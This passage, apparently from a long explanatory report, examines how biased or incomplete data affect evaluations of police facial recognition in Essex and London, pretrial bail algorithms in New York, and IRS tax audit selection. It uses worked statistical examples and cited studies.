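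The record of no false matches is encouraging, but it shares a weakness with Chicago's gunshot alerts. Officers can be sure who someone is only if they speak to that person. The figures imply that about 30 of the 173 alerts led to no intervention, and in those cases the force could check the match only by comparing two pictures. For one deployment, the force's website lists no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention, which could mean that officers stopped the wrong person after a correct alert.

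Before the pause, too, the force recorded far fewer false alerts than the laboratory's rate implies. For 2.6 million faces and a list of 2,000, that rate predicts about 50 false alerts, but the force recorded 4. The laboratory's rate may be too high for Essex, because it depends heavily on one woman and 28 per cent of the laboratory's participants were Black. The force's count of faces may also include people who passed more than once. Either way, the false alert rate looks low, and is probably lower than the laboratory predicted.

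The force's deployment records can't show the disparity that the Cambridge researchers found. The force examined its past deployments and reported no disparity in alerts, interventions or arrests. But a wanted person whom the software misses leaves no record, and the force doesn't routinely record the ethnicity of the people on its watchlists. It could be catching 60 per cent of the wanted Black people who pass and 50 per cent of the wanted white people, and its records would not show it. The Cambridge researchers could measure the difference because they knew who was walking past.

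Cambridge also examined who appears on the watchlists and whether deployments affect crime. According to a summary by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, it found no noticeable impact on crime during or after deployments. This is weak evidence against the cameras, because a van that visits a town for a few hours would have to deter a lot of crime for the effect to be noticeable. Arrests are a better measure of what the force gained. Up to the pause, it made about one arrest for every 21,500 faces scanned.

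### Who passes the cameras in London

The Met uses live face recognition far more than Essex does. According to the Home Office, the London cameras helped police make over 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, and the offences involved included burglary, domestic abuse and rape.

The Met carried out 180 deployments in 2024, and 92 of them, or 51 per cent, were in areas where the Black share of the population was above London's average. That is probably more than an even spread would have put there, because when a group is concentrated in some parts of a city, its share is usually above the average in fewer than half of the areas.

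A count of deployments is also a poor measure of exposure. A van outside a busy station scans many more people than one on a quiet high street, and many of them live elsewhere. Any estimate of racial bias requires the share of scanned faces that belong to Black people. Police delete the image of anyone who doesn't match, which protects privacy but means nobody can look up that share. Observers could estimate it by standing beside the van and counting a sample of the people who pass.

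### Eight false alerts out of ten

In 2024–25 the Met's cameras made about three million scans and produced ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. The Met has said the imbalance is not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on the missing denominator. Suppose that everyone scanned has the same chance of a false alert, and that each alert is independent of the others. The chance that eight or more of ten false alerts involve Black people is then

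P = 45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)² + 10 × p⁹ × (1 − p) + p¹⁰

where p is the Black share of people scanned. The number 45 counts the ways to choose which eight of the ten involve Black people.

| Black share of people scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5%, the share of London's population | 0.0004% |
| 27%, about the share in Lewisham, the highest of any borough | 0.07% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
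| 50% | 5.5% |

At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the Met's statement holds only if Black people made up about half of those scanned, or 44 per cent under a stricter test that allows for an imbalance in either direction. A share that high seems very unlikely across the whole city. It would support the Met's defence of the software, but it would also be a striking fact about where the Met puts its cameras and would confirm the critics' complaint about exposure.

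The Met may have compared false alerts with something other than the crowd, such as the people on its watchlists or all the people who set off alerts. The expected Black share of false alerts could well be higher in that case. The Met may also have meant that false positive rates are tiny for everyone. If 13.5 per cent of the people scanned were Black, their false positive rate was about 1 in 50,000 and everyone else's was about 1 in 1.3 million, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. However, a difference can be statistically significant even when it is too small to matter much.

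The weakest assumption is that the alerts were independent. If one man walked past the same camera three times, or one blurred photograph matched several people, ten alerts would contain less information than ten separate events. The Met could settle this by publishing how many people and how many watchlist images were involved. If there were only five separate incidents and four involved Black people, the chance of at least four would be about 0.15 per cent if the Black share of people scanned matched the citywide share, and nearly 9 per cent if it was 40 per cent.

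Ten alerts are also too few to tell how large the difference is. If the alerts are independent, the long-run share involving Black people could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. If Black people were a fifth of those scanned, even 44 per cent would mean they faced about three times the risk per scan that other people did.

### How the watchlist shifts the risk

The risk per scan can differ between groups even if the software recognises Black faces as well as others. Most false matches are between people who look alike, so an innocent person's risk depends on how many similar faces are on the watchlist. The laboratory notes in its report that the make-up of a watchlist can change how false alerts are distributed among groups.

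The accounting for wrongful actions in the opening section can be extended to include this:

false alerts per resident = scans per resident × similar faces on the list × chance that two similar faces match

Suppose the software falsely matches two people from the same demographic group 1 time in 10 million, whatever the group, and that false matches between groups are too rare to count. A list of 2,000 photographs includes 800 of young Black men and 200 of young Asian men. Each time they pass the cameras, a young Black man who isn't on the list has a 1 in 12,500 chance of a false alert, and a young Asian man who isn't on it has a 1 in 50,000 chance. If the Black man also passes the cameras twice as often, he can expect eight times as many false alerts as the Asian man, even though a test that compared pairs of faces would show the same error rate for both groups.

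The real differences may be larger or smaller, because software seldom has the same error rate for every kind of face. The laboratory's custody images were balanced between Black, Asian and white people, so the gap between Black and white participants in its results can't have come from the list and probably came from the software. In London the list and the software may both contribute, but the laboratory's figures can't separate their effects, because they are for Corsight and the Met uses different software.

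Police build watchlists largely from photographs of people they have arrested before. Computer Weekly cites research by Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021), who argue that this directs attention to "the usual suspects". If police have arrested more Black people for drug possession because they patrolled certain streets more heavily, custody records will contain more Black faces than offending alone would produce. This bias would affect a watchlist of people wanted for murder much less than one drawn from everyone with a minor warrant.

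### The argument that cameras follow crime

Defenders of the cameras can reply that police put them where wanted people are likely to be. Essex Police (2026), for example, require reasonable grounds to suspect that someone on the watchlist will come to the chosen location. If more robberies and assaults happen in some parts of London, more of the people wanted for them will probably be there, and so will more of their victims, many of whom are Black. Spreading the vans evenly across the city would spare some innocent residents of those areas a scan that lasts under a second, but it would also leave more dangerous people at large near their homes. An arrest for rape or domestic abuse also prevents much more harm than an officer causes by speaking to the wrong person in the street.

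This argument is serious, and the low number of false alerts strengthens it. If the Met's figures are right, about eight Black Londoners a year face a false alert, while the cameras lead to hundreds of arrests. At the same rate, five times as many scans would still produce only about 50 false alerts a year.

Zoë Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that police use the cameras disproportionately against Black people and mainly make arrests for theft. Theft has victims too, but the comparison with preventing a rape is misleading if most arrests are for shoplifting.

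Supporters also argue that the cameras deter crime. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia cites a 10.5 per cent fall in local crime during one study of the cameras and gives deterrence as the likely cause. The fall could also be part of a wider decline, and checking this would require the crime trend over the same months in similar places without cameras.

Researchers could test the claim that cameras follow crime if the Met published the place, time and number of scans for each deployment. They could then compare these with a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as victim surveys, homicides or hospital admissions for stab wounds. If the claim is true, two areas with the same level of violence should get about the same number of scans, whatever the race of their residents.

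It would also help to compare the number of correct alerts per scan in different areas. Suppose that police get 10 correct alerts per 10,000 scans in mostly white areas and 4 in areas with more Black residents. That would suggest that they scan too much in the areas with more Black residents, since they would find more wanted people by moving some vans to the mostly white areas. Equal rates would be harder to interpret. If a watchlist contains people whom police arrested because they patrolled an area heavily, scans there will produce more correct alerts partly for that reason. Researchers should therefore separate alerts for serious offences reported by victims from alerts for bail breaches and minor warrants.

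The Met could test whether the cameras protect local people by listing high-crime places where it would be willing to deploy them and choosing among those places at random. The places it didn't choose would show what would have happened without cameras. The Met wouldn't have to send vans to quiet suburbs.

The ICO has told police forces to test routinely for bias, including bias that comes from who is on their watchlists. Its audit of Essex Police found a reasonable level of assurance that the force's live face recognition complied with data protection law, according to Biometric Update. A data protection audit can establish whether a force keeps proper records and controls its watchlists, but it can't replace a field test of the software or a count of who was scanned.

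### A threshold raised and lowered within weeks

Police also use face recognition after a crime, by comparing a suspect's picture with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. After learning that this software was biased, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the next month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent.

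The forces had lost three-quarters of their possible matches, but not necessarily three-quarters of their correct ones. Judging the decision would require knowing how many of the lost matches identified the right person and how many led officers to question someone innocent. False positives at the lower threshold also affected some groups more than others. The National Physical Laboratory later found that at some settings the software returned them for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

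A false lead from retrospective face-matching software can do more damage than one in the street, where the officer can ask the person for a name. Wilding and Booth describe how police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

### Rite Aid's store cameras

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in some of its stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. In a December 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff acted on alerts by following customers, searching them, accusing them in front of others or calling the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

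About 80 per cent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Stores in these other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have face recognition as the rest. The commission also alleged that false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian communities, so the higher error rate compounded the greater exposure.

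Rite Aid had loaded low-quality images into its database, including some from security cameras and employees' phones. During one five-day period, a single image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. One person could not have visited that many stores across the United States in five days, so counting the alerts per image would have exposed the error. The commission alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its false matches afterwards. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that bans it for five years from using face recognition for surveillance.

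## Bail decisions in New York, where outcomes are seen only for those released

When police in New York City arrest someone, a judge decides at a short hearing whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant outright or set money bail, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. A program that predicts who will miss a court date might help judges decide, but developers can test it only on defendants who were released, because nobody knows whether those held in jail until trial would have shown up in court.

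The Cambridge researchers filled a similar gap in the Essex data by sending actors past the cameras. But a court can't release a random sample of the people it considers dangerous, so bail researchers have had to rely on decisions judges had already made.

### What the court's files leave out

X is the information in a defendant's file, such as the charge and past convictions. Z is what the judge sees but the file leaves out, such as an employer who comes to court to vouch for the defendant. The judge uses both to choose D, which is 1 for release and 0 for detention. Y is 1 if the defendant would miss court if released, and 0 otherwise. The records contain Y only for defendants with D equal to 1.

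A program predicts Y from X alone. Its error rate has two parts:

error rate for everyone = share released × error rate among released + share detained × error rate among detained

The last term is missing from the records. If judges relied only on X, an evaluator could estimate that term from the outcomes of released defendants with the same kind of file. But judges also rely on Z, so a detained defendant may be riskier than a released one with an identical file.

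Take a judge who sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700. A program labels each of the 1,000 as low or high risk.

| Program's label | Released | Missed court | Detained | Would have missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 600 | 60 | 200 | 100 |
| High risk | 100 | 50 | 100 | 70 |

Among released defendants, the program's predictions are correct for 540 people in the low-risk group and 50 in the high-risk group, or 84 per cent. Among detained defendants they are correct for only 170 of 300, so accuracy across all defendants is 76 per cent. An evaluator can't see the last column and can conclude only that overall accuracy is between 59 and 89 per cent.

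The gap matters most if the court starts to follow the program and releases all 800 people with a low-risk label. One in ten low-risk defendants in the records missed court, so the court would expect 80 missed dates, but the actual number would be 160.

The program's accuracy on released defendants could also understate its accuracy on detained ones. If the judge's 200 low-risk detainees were people with steady lives who couldn't pay bail, nearly all of them might have returned to court had they been released.

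### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced a partial way out in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Some judges release many more people than others, so a lenient judge's records contain outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have held. Their method, contraction, starts from the lenient judge's released defendants and lets the program shrink the group:

1. Find the most lenient judge. She had 1,000 cases and released 900 people, of whom 180 missed court.
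2. Have the program rank those 900 by risk.
3. Pick a stricter release rate to test, here 70 per cent, and drop the 200 people whom the program ranks riskiest.
4. Count the missed court dates among the 700 left. If 90 of the 180 were among the people dropped, 90 remain.
5. Divide by all 1,000 defendants, which gives a failure rate of 9 per cent.
6. Compare this with a judge who released 700 of 1,000 similar defendants. If 120 of them missed court, that judge's failure rate is 12 per cent.

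The program would have prevented a quarter of the stricter judge's failures without jailing more people. But with only 1,000 cases on each side of the comparison, the margin of error on the three-point difference is almost three points, so in practice an evaluator would pool cases from several judges.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges see similar defendants. A judge who works the weekday shift in a quiet borough may release 90 per cent because most of her cases are minor, and a program tested on her defendants would look better than it is. Courts that assign cases roughly at random avoid this problem. Contraction also can't test a release rate above the most lenient judge's, here 90 per cent.

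The hardest assumption concerns the 100 people the lenient judge never released. The 9 per cent figure is right for a court where she decides first and the program then detains 200 more. A program working alone might release some of her 100 detainees. If it would release 20 of them, it must detain 20 of the 700 to stay within its limit. If 8 of the 20 it newly detains had missed court, the count falls from 90 to 82. The 20 it newly releases, whose outcomes are unknown, add between 0 and 20, so the true failure rate is between 8.2 and 10.2 per cent, still lower than the stricter judge's.

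If the program would release all 100, it has to hold 100 more of the 700. With 25 missed court dates among them, the range becomes 6.5 to 16.5 per cent, and nobody can tell whether the program is better than the judge. An evaluator can still count the disagreements, because the program can score the detained defendants from their files without their outcomes.

### The New York study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They used data on the defendants judges had released to train a program to predict missed court dates from the current charge and past record. Then they ranked all the defendants by predicted risk and asked what would happen if judges jailed people in that order, starting with the highest-risk.

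According to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, one such policy would cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, and another would jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more crime. "Crime" here means missed court dates, which is what the program predicted. The other kinds of crime studied, including violent crime, would also fall.

Part of the case against the judges rests on observed outcomes. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released missed court. The headline figures also require estimates, because following a new ranking would mean releasing some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues used released defendants with similar files to estimate how those people would have behaved, and checked the result using the near-random assignment of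 cases to judges.

The 24.7 per cent figure is probably more reliable than the 41.9 per cent figure, because it applies to the current release rate, where the records of many lenient judges provide evidence. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, put the average release rate in New York at 73 per cent. Jailing 41.9 per cent fewer people would raise it to about 84 per cent. That is close to the rate of the city's most lenient judges, so few judges' records can show what happens at that level.

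### Whether judges were making mistakes

Critics can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that a missed court date is the right outcome to measure. It treats someone who overslept before a hearing on a minor charge the same as someone who fled a robbery trial. A judge may also care about violence, or about a defendant who will lose her job if she spends a week in jail. In non-felony cases, the risk of not appearing was the only legal ground for the decision, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government digest of the study. So the choice of outcome followed the law, though judges may have weighed other factors.

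According to the digest, the study left out the decisions about whether to set bail and how much. This gap matters because a New York judge who set bail at $1,000 didn't know whether the defendant would end up in jail. As in Kentucky, judges may also depart from a program's recommendations, so the simulated gains are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data to test whether the judges were making mistakes, since they might instead have had other aims or known things that the files omit. A judge who cares only about whether defendants come to court, and who reads the risk correctly, will release people below some level of risk and hold those above it. Whatever private information she has, the people she releases should be less likely on average to miss court than those she holds, and this should be true between any two types of defendant.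 Suppose that half of the released defendants of one type miss court, while the records of more lenient judges imply that at most 40 per cent of the detained defendants of another type would have done so. No private information can explain that pattern, so she must be misjudging some defendants' risk.

An unusual preference could explain it, however. If the judge deliberately goes easier on parents of young children, a comparison between parents and other defendants measures her values rather than her errors. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which characteristics a judge may legitimately care about.

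Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a published estimate by Ashesh Rambachan, who developed the test, that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about risk. The true share could be higher, because the data on the remaining judges are consistent both with good judgement and with mistakes that the test can't detect.

### Violence is much rarer than missed court dates

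A program that helps with missed court dates may be of little use for violence, which is what the public worries about most. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works with a base rate of 3 per cent for violent rearrest. It measures a program by its likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The chance that a flag is right follows from

odds that a flagged person is violent = likelihood ratio × odds before the flag

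At a base rate of 3 per cent, the odds that a defendant will commit a violent offence are about 1 to 32 before the program flags them, so it needs a likelihood ratio of 32 for half of its flags to be right. Existing programs have ratios between 2 and 6. To prevent one person from committing a violent offence, a court would have to detain about six people at a ratio of 6, or about 17 at a ratio of 2.

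Selective labels could undermine this, because the 3 per cent comes from people whom judges released. The paper first replies that the rate among released defendants is exactly what a judge needs to know, but this is wrong for any defendant who differs from them. Its second reply, that doubling the base rate to 6 per cent still leaves a required ratio of about 16, is much better. Doubling is generous, because if judges detain 27 per cent of defendants, and those people are twice as dangerous as the rest, the overall rate rises by only about a quarter.

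The paper also cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who compared defendants assigned to lenient and strict judges. Releasing borderline defendants, whom one judge would hold and another would not, led to about one more violent crime for every 200 people released.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction compares a program with judges, but it doesn't measure what share of all defendants would offend if released, which an evaluator needs to know to calculate the program's overall accuracy. If a judge released every defendant randomly assigned to her, that share could be observed directly, but New York has no such judge. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimate it by extrapolating from the pattern among actual judges.

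In a hypothetical example, judges who release 70 per cent of defendants see misconduct from 28 per cent of those they release. The figure is 31 per cent for judges who release 80 per cent and 34 per cent for judges who release 90 per cent. A straight line through the three points reaches 37 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent, which is the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants.

The last step, extending the line to the point where everyone is released, goes beyond the data. Judges who release 90 per cent of defendants see about 31 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants. The ten people they detain could add anywhere from none to ten more, so the records alone show only that the true rate is between about 31 and 41 per cent. Narrowing this to 37 per cent requires assuming that the line continues. The closer the most lenient judges come to releasing everyone, the less the estimate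 depends on this assumption.

In New York some judges release 85 per cent of defendants or more, and the data are large, with 595,186 cases and 268 judges. Arnold and colleagues define misconduct as missing court or being arrested again, and fit a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Their later work describes the same period, and together the figures look like this:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
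|---|---|---|
| Released | 76% | 69% |
| Misconduct among released | 27% | 34% |
| Estimated misconduct if judges released everyone | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Implied misconduct among detained | about 59% | about 65% |

The last row follows from the others. If the extrapolation is right, detained defendants would have misbehaved about twice as often as released ones. That would mean New York's judges were detecting a good deal of risk, even if a program could do better. Anyone who assumed that all defendants would behave like the released ones would have understated the overall rate of misbehavior by eight to ten percentage points.

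The method also requires that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. If lenient judges tended to order closer supervision, the defendants they released would commit less misconduct than if other judges had released them, and the line would underestimate misconduct.

### What the extrapolation shows about race

The 2021 study used these estimates to compare Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A program trained like Kleinberg and colleagues', without race as an input, recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for the white defendants. Before adjusting for potential misconduct, the gap was 10.4 points, so differences in misconduct explained only about a quarter of it. A simpler program gave a similar gap of 6.7 points.

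In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) attribute about two-thirds of the judges' own seven-point release gap, or just under five points, to racial discrimination. These figures suggest that a court that replaced its judges with this program, and released the same number of people, would treat equally risky defendants more unequally than before. That casts some doubt on the claim that the program can reduce racial disparities, though Kleinberg and colleagues say only that such gains "can be achieved", and a court could choose a release rule designed to achieve them.

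Surprisingly, missing outcomes had little effect on the gap. When the researchers repeated the calculation using only released defendants, the gap was just 1.2 points smaller. An auditor who did not account for selective labels would have reached nearly the same conclusion about race in this court.

The effect on accuracy was larger. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found that training a program on the extrapolated figures lowered its mean squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions fall from outcomes, by about 12.5 per cent. They measured this improvement with the same extrapolated figures, so an error in the curve would also make the estimated gain wrong.

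They also traced where the racial gap comes from. An input widens the gap if it differs between Black and white defendants who pose the same risk, and its contribution is

difference in the input at equal risk × weight the program gives it

If 40 per cent of Black defendants and 30 per cent of equally risky white defendants have an old felony conviction, and a conviction adds 20 points to the risk score, this input raises Black defendants' scores by two points on average relative to white defendants' scores. The remedy is to subtract the difference in conviction rates, 0.1, from each Black defendant's conviction variable before training. Doing the same for every input removed a 2.5-point gap in average risk scores and kept almost all of the gain in accuracy.

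A court might not be allowed to use such a program because it adjusts people's records by race, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that American law may treat this as discrimination in itself. The comparison also treats recorded misconduct as actual misconduct, although a rearrest depends partly on where police patrol.

### Bounds that widen with the assumption

Many institutions don't assign cases at random. A bank, for example, may have one credit policy and no lenient branch. In that case, an evaluator can state how much the people whose outcomes are unseen might differ from the rest, and use that assumption to calculate a range of possible results.

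In this example, judges release 90 per cent of group A, and 22 per cent of those released miss court. They release 60 per cent of group B, and 20 per cent of those released miss court. The table shows the possible rate of missing court for each whole group, assuming that detained people would be at least as likely to miss court as those released.

| How much riskier the detained may be | Group A | Group B |
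|---|---|---|
| No riskier | 22% | 20% |
| Up to 1.5 times | 22–23.1% | 20–24% |
| Up to twice | 22–24.2% | 20–28% |
| No assumption at all | 19.8–29.8% | 12–52% |

If detained and released people are equally risky, group A is the riskier group. If detained people are 1.5 times as risky as released people in both groups, group B is riskier, because judges detained four times as large a share of it. The assumed difference can also change whether a program looks too harsh or too lenient. A program that gives both groups an average risk of 21 per cent is too harsh on B if detained and released people are equally risky (the first row). If detained people are twice as risky, it is too lenient on both groups, and more so on B.

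*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops this approach for many performance measures, including error rates. Using loan records from a large Australian financial institution, Rambachan and colleagues found that evaluations of credit scores across groups changed meaningfully with the assumption. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) takes a similar approach to bail, adding a hypothetical unobserved factor that affects both the judge's decision and the chance of a missed court date, then recalculating the results as the factor gets stronger.

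Bounds show the range of results the data can support, but not which row of the table is true. Evidence from elsewhere can help with that choice. The New York extrapolation implies a ratio of about two between detained and released defendants, but part of that difference is visible in their files, so the ratio between people with the same file should be smaller. An auditor can conclude that a program fails if it does so in every plausible row, but if the verdict depends on the row, nobody knows yet whether the program passes.

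### Knowledge from outside the files

In medicine, outside figures can sometimes replace a lenient judge. Doctors learn whether a patient has a disease only if they test for it, but health agencies often know how common the disease is in the population. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, used this for breast cancer in 54,746 younger British women. Over ten years 51 per cent had a mammogram, and about 3 per cent of those tested received a diagnosis. Published statistics put the rate for all such women at about 2 per cent. The untested women must make up the difference:

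0.02 = 0.51 × 0.03 + 0.49 × rate among untested

This gives a rate of about 1 per cent, a third of the rate among tested women. The result is sensitive to rounding. If the 3 per cent were really 2.5, the rate would be 1.5 per cent, and if it were 3.5, the rate would be 0.4 per cent.

The population figure determines the average risk among untested women, but not which of them are at risk. To help estimate that, the researchers also assumed that some characteristics affect doctors' decisions to test only through the risk of disease. For example, two women with the same risk should have the same chance of being tested, regardless of height. On 200 simulated datasets, the population figure and this assumption each generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate.

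The approach is hard to apply to bail because no agency publishes the share of defendants who would miss court if judges released everyone. Lenders have the same problem with applicants whom every bank turns down.

Judges themselves are another source of outside knowledge. If nearly all of them would detain a certain kind of defendant, there will be almost no outcomes for such defendants, and a program trained on the rest may rate them as safe by accident. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), propose treating the experts' shared decision as the missing outcome. The program then learns that these defendants are high risk.

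This substitutes judges' opinions for the missing outcomes, and judges who agree can all be wrong. A developer who doesn't want to rely on those opinions can use them only as a check, by looking at how the program scores defendants whom the judges agree should be detained. If it rates many of them as low risk, either the judges share a prejudice or the program underestimates some risks, and someone should find out which before its scores are used to release people. In simulations of calls to a child-abuse hotline, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that combining expert agreement with observed outcomes worked best in every scenario except the approach's known failure mode.

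### Unfairness that survives a correction

A developer may try to make a program fair by equalising its error rates between groups. If outcomes are known only for people whom judges released, the developer can equalise error rates only among those people. Kallus and Zhou (2018) showed in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that the program can then remain unfair among everyone else, often to the same group that the original decisions harmed.

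Suppose that in each of two groups, 700 defendants would return to court if released, but the judge wrongly detains more of them in group B than in group A.

| Defendants who would return to court | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 650 | 500 |
| Released, and wrongly flagged | 65 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Detained | 50 | 200 |
| Detained, and wrongly flagged | 15 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| False positive rate for all 700 | 11.4% | 15.7% |

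The program looks perfectly fair in the records. But it flags detained people more often because their files look worse, and group B has four times as many detained people.

How much the missing outcomes matter varies. In New York, Arnold and colleagues also built versions of their adjusted program from released defendants alone, and the remaining racial gap was small and statistically insignificant. But that is one court, and it releases most defendants. The error could be much larger for a lender that rejects half its applicants.

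Regulators often care less about whether a program is perfectly fair than about whether a better one was available. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of programs that cannot be made more accurate for one group without becoming less accurate for the other or treating the groups less equally. They measure equal treatment by whether both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate, which doesn't require observing outcomes.

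When outcomes are missing, the frontier is uncertain, but we can sometimes prove that a program is not on it. Suppose there are two types of defendant in the same group, with 100 people of each type. Judges released 90 of each, and 9 of the first type and 72 of the second missed court. Even if all ten detained people of the first type would have missed court, the total would be only 19, compared with at least 72 for the second. A program that detains the first type and releases the second is therefore worse than one that does the reverse, whatever the missing outcomes are, and the number of people in jail is the same under both. Liu and her co-authors show how to construct such an improvement when one exists for both groups. If judges had released only 30 of each type, the data would often be too incomplete to show which program is better.

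### Moving a program to another court

A program's results can also mislead because its new court sees different people, on top of the missing outcomes in the old one. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems at once. Each observed case gets a weight:

weight = (how common such cases are in the new court ÷ how common they are in the old one) × (1 ÷ chance that the old court released them)

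In the old court, 80 per cent of defendants are first-timers and 20 per cent are repeat defendants. Judges release 90 per cent of first-timers and half of repeat defendants, and the program is wrong for 10 per cent of first-timers and 30 per cent of repeat defendants. Its error rate is 12.4 per cent among released defendants and 14 per cent among all defendants. If first-timers make up only 40 per cent of defendants in the new court, the error rate there is 22 per cent. Weighting the old court's released defendants gives the same figure, with each repeat defendant counted six times and each first-timer a little over half a time.

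The calculation works only if the old court released at least some defendants of every kind who appear in the new one. It also assumes that the same kind of defendant behaves the same way in both places, and that judges chose whom to release using only what is in the files. The last assumption fails if, for example, a judge is swayed by an employer who vouches for a defendant in court. It is more plausible in a hospital that orders tests by protocol. Ulichney and Coston tried their method on intensive-care records, where it tracked the true error better than methods that correct for only one of the two problems. Nobody can check the assumptions about behaviour and release decisions from the data alone.

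The rules a court follows can also change while the program it uses stays the same. In April 2019 New York lawmakers required judges to release people charged with almost all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, and later reversed parts of the law, according to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice. The researchers behind the city's newer scoring tool had to check whether it still predicted well, and said that it did after slight adjustments.

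The law also provides evidence that earlier researchers lacked. For the charges it covers, judges had to release people they might have held before, much as the imaginary judge who releases everyone would. Researchers could check the old extrapolations against what happened to those people, although the pandemic began soon after the law took effect and changed both crime and the courts.

### Programs that change the outcomes they predict

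A high risk score might lead a court to phone a defendant the day before a hearing, and the call might prevent the absence that the program predicted. Developers usually deal with such changes in behaviour by retraining the program on recent data. If they can see everyone's outcome, repeated retraining can lead to a program that fits the behaviour it produces, so that further retraining no longer changes it.

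Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining can fail badly when a lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. In their example, every applicant would repay. The program has a single setting, which controls how strongly it favours one type of applicant, a tenth of the total, over the rest. With complete data, retraining would turn the setting down to zero and the program would accept everyone. But the lender accepts only the favoured tenth and sees them all repay, so retraining turns the setting up to its maximum, and the lender never learns that the others would repay too. This feedback loop can occur without any change in people's behaviour, and it resembles the one in the urn model of police patrols.

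Their remedy is to keep rejected applicants in the calculation, give each a range for the chance of repayment, and train against the worst case within that range. The resulting program stays within a known distance of the one that complete data would have produced, and the distance shrinks as the ranges narrow. If the lender knows nothing about rejected applicants, the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent and the guarantee is of little use. In simulated lending, the method performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome visible.

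## Tax audits in the United States and the use of random checks

A tax agency can audit people at random, whereas a court can't release defendants at random to find out who would come back. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) randomly audits thousands of taxpayers a year. Researchers have used the results to study which errors the agency's usual methods miss, and why those methods led it to audit Black taxpayers at three to five times the rate of other taxpayers.

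### How the IRS picks returns

Americans report their own income tax on a return. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports 780,627 ordinary audits among about 148 million returns for 2014, or about one in 190. The IRS conducts about 70 per cent of its audits by post. In these audits, it asks the taxpayer for documents to support a few items on the return, and it generally disallows those items if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time.

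One scoring system, the Discriminant Function, estimates how likely an audit is to significantly change the tax on a return. Another, the Dependent Database, selected about three-quarters of the audited returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) in 2014. This credit pays low- and middle-income workers up to a few thousand dollars a year, depending mainly on income and number of children. The database combines rules and risk scores based on the return and other records, such as birth certificates. No examiner reviews its selections.

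Ordinary audits show whether suspicious returns were wrong, but reveal little about the 99.5 per cent of returns that aren't audited. If a new kind of evasion doesn't raise a return's score, the IRS won't audit those returns and its files won't show the problem. Audit outcomes can also mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of postal EITC audits in which up to 75 per cent ended in a finding of noncompliance because the letter was returned undelivered, nobody answered or the answer was insufficient. Some of those people may have been entitled to the credit.

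### What a random sample adds

The IRS's earlier research audits made taxpayers document every item on their returns. Many found this burdensome, and opposition in Congress led the IRS to replace the audits in 2000 with the National Research Program (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The newer programme examines roughly 13,000 to 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year and still checks them almost line by line.

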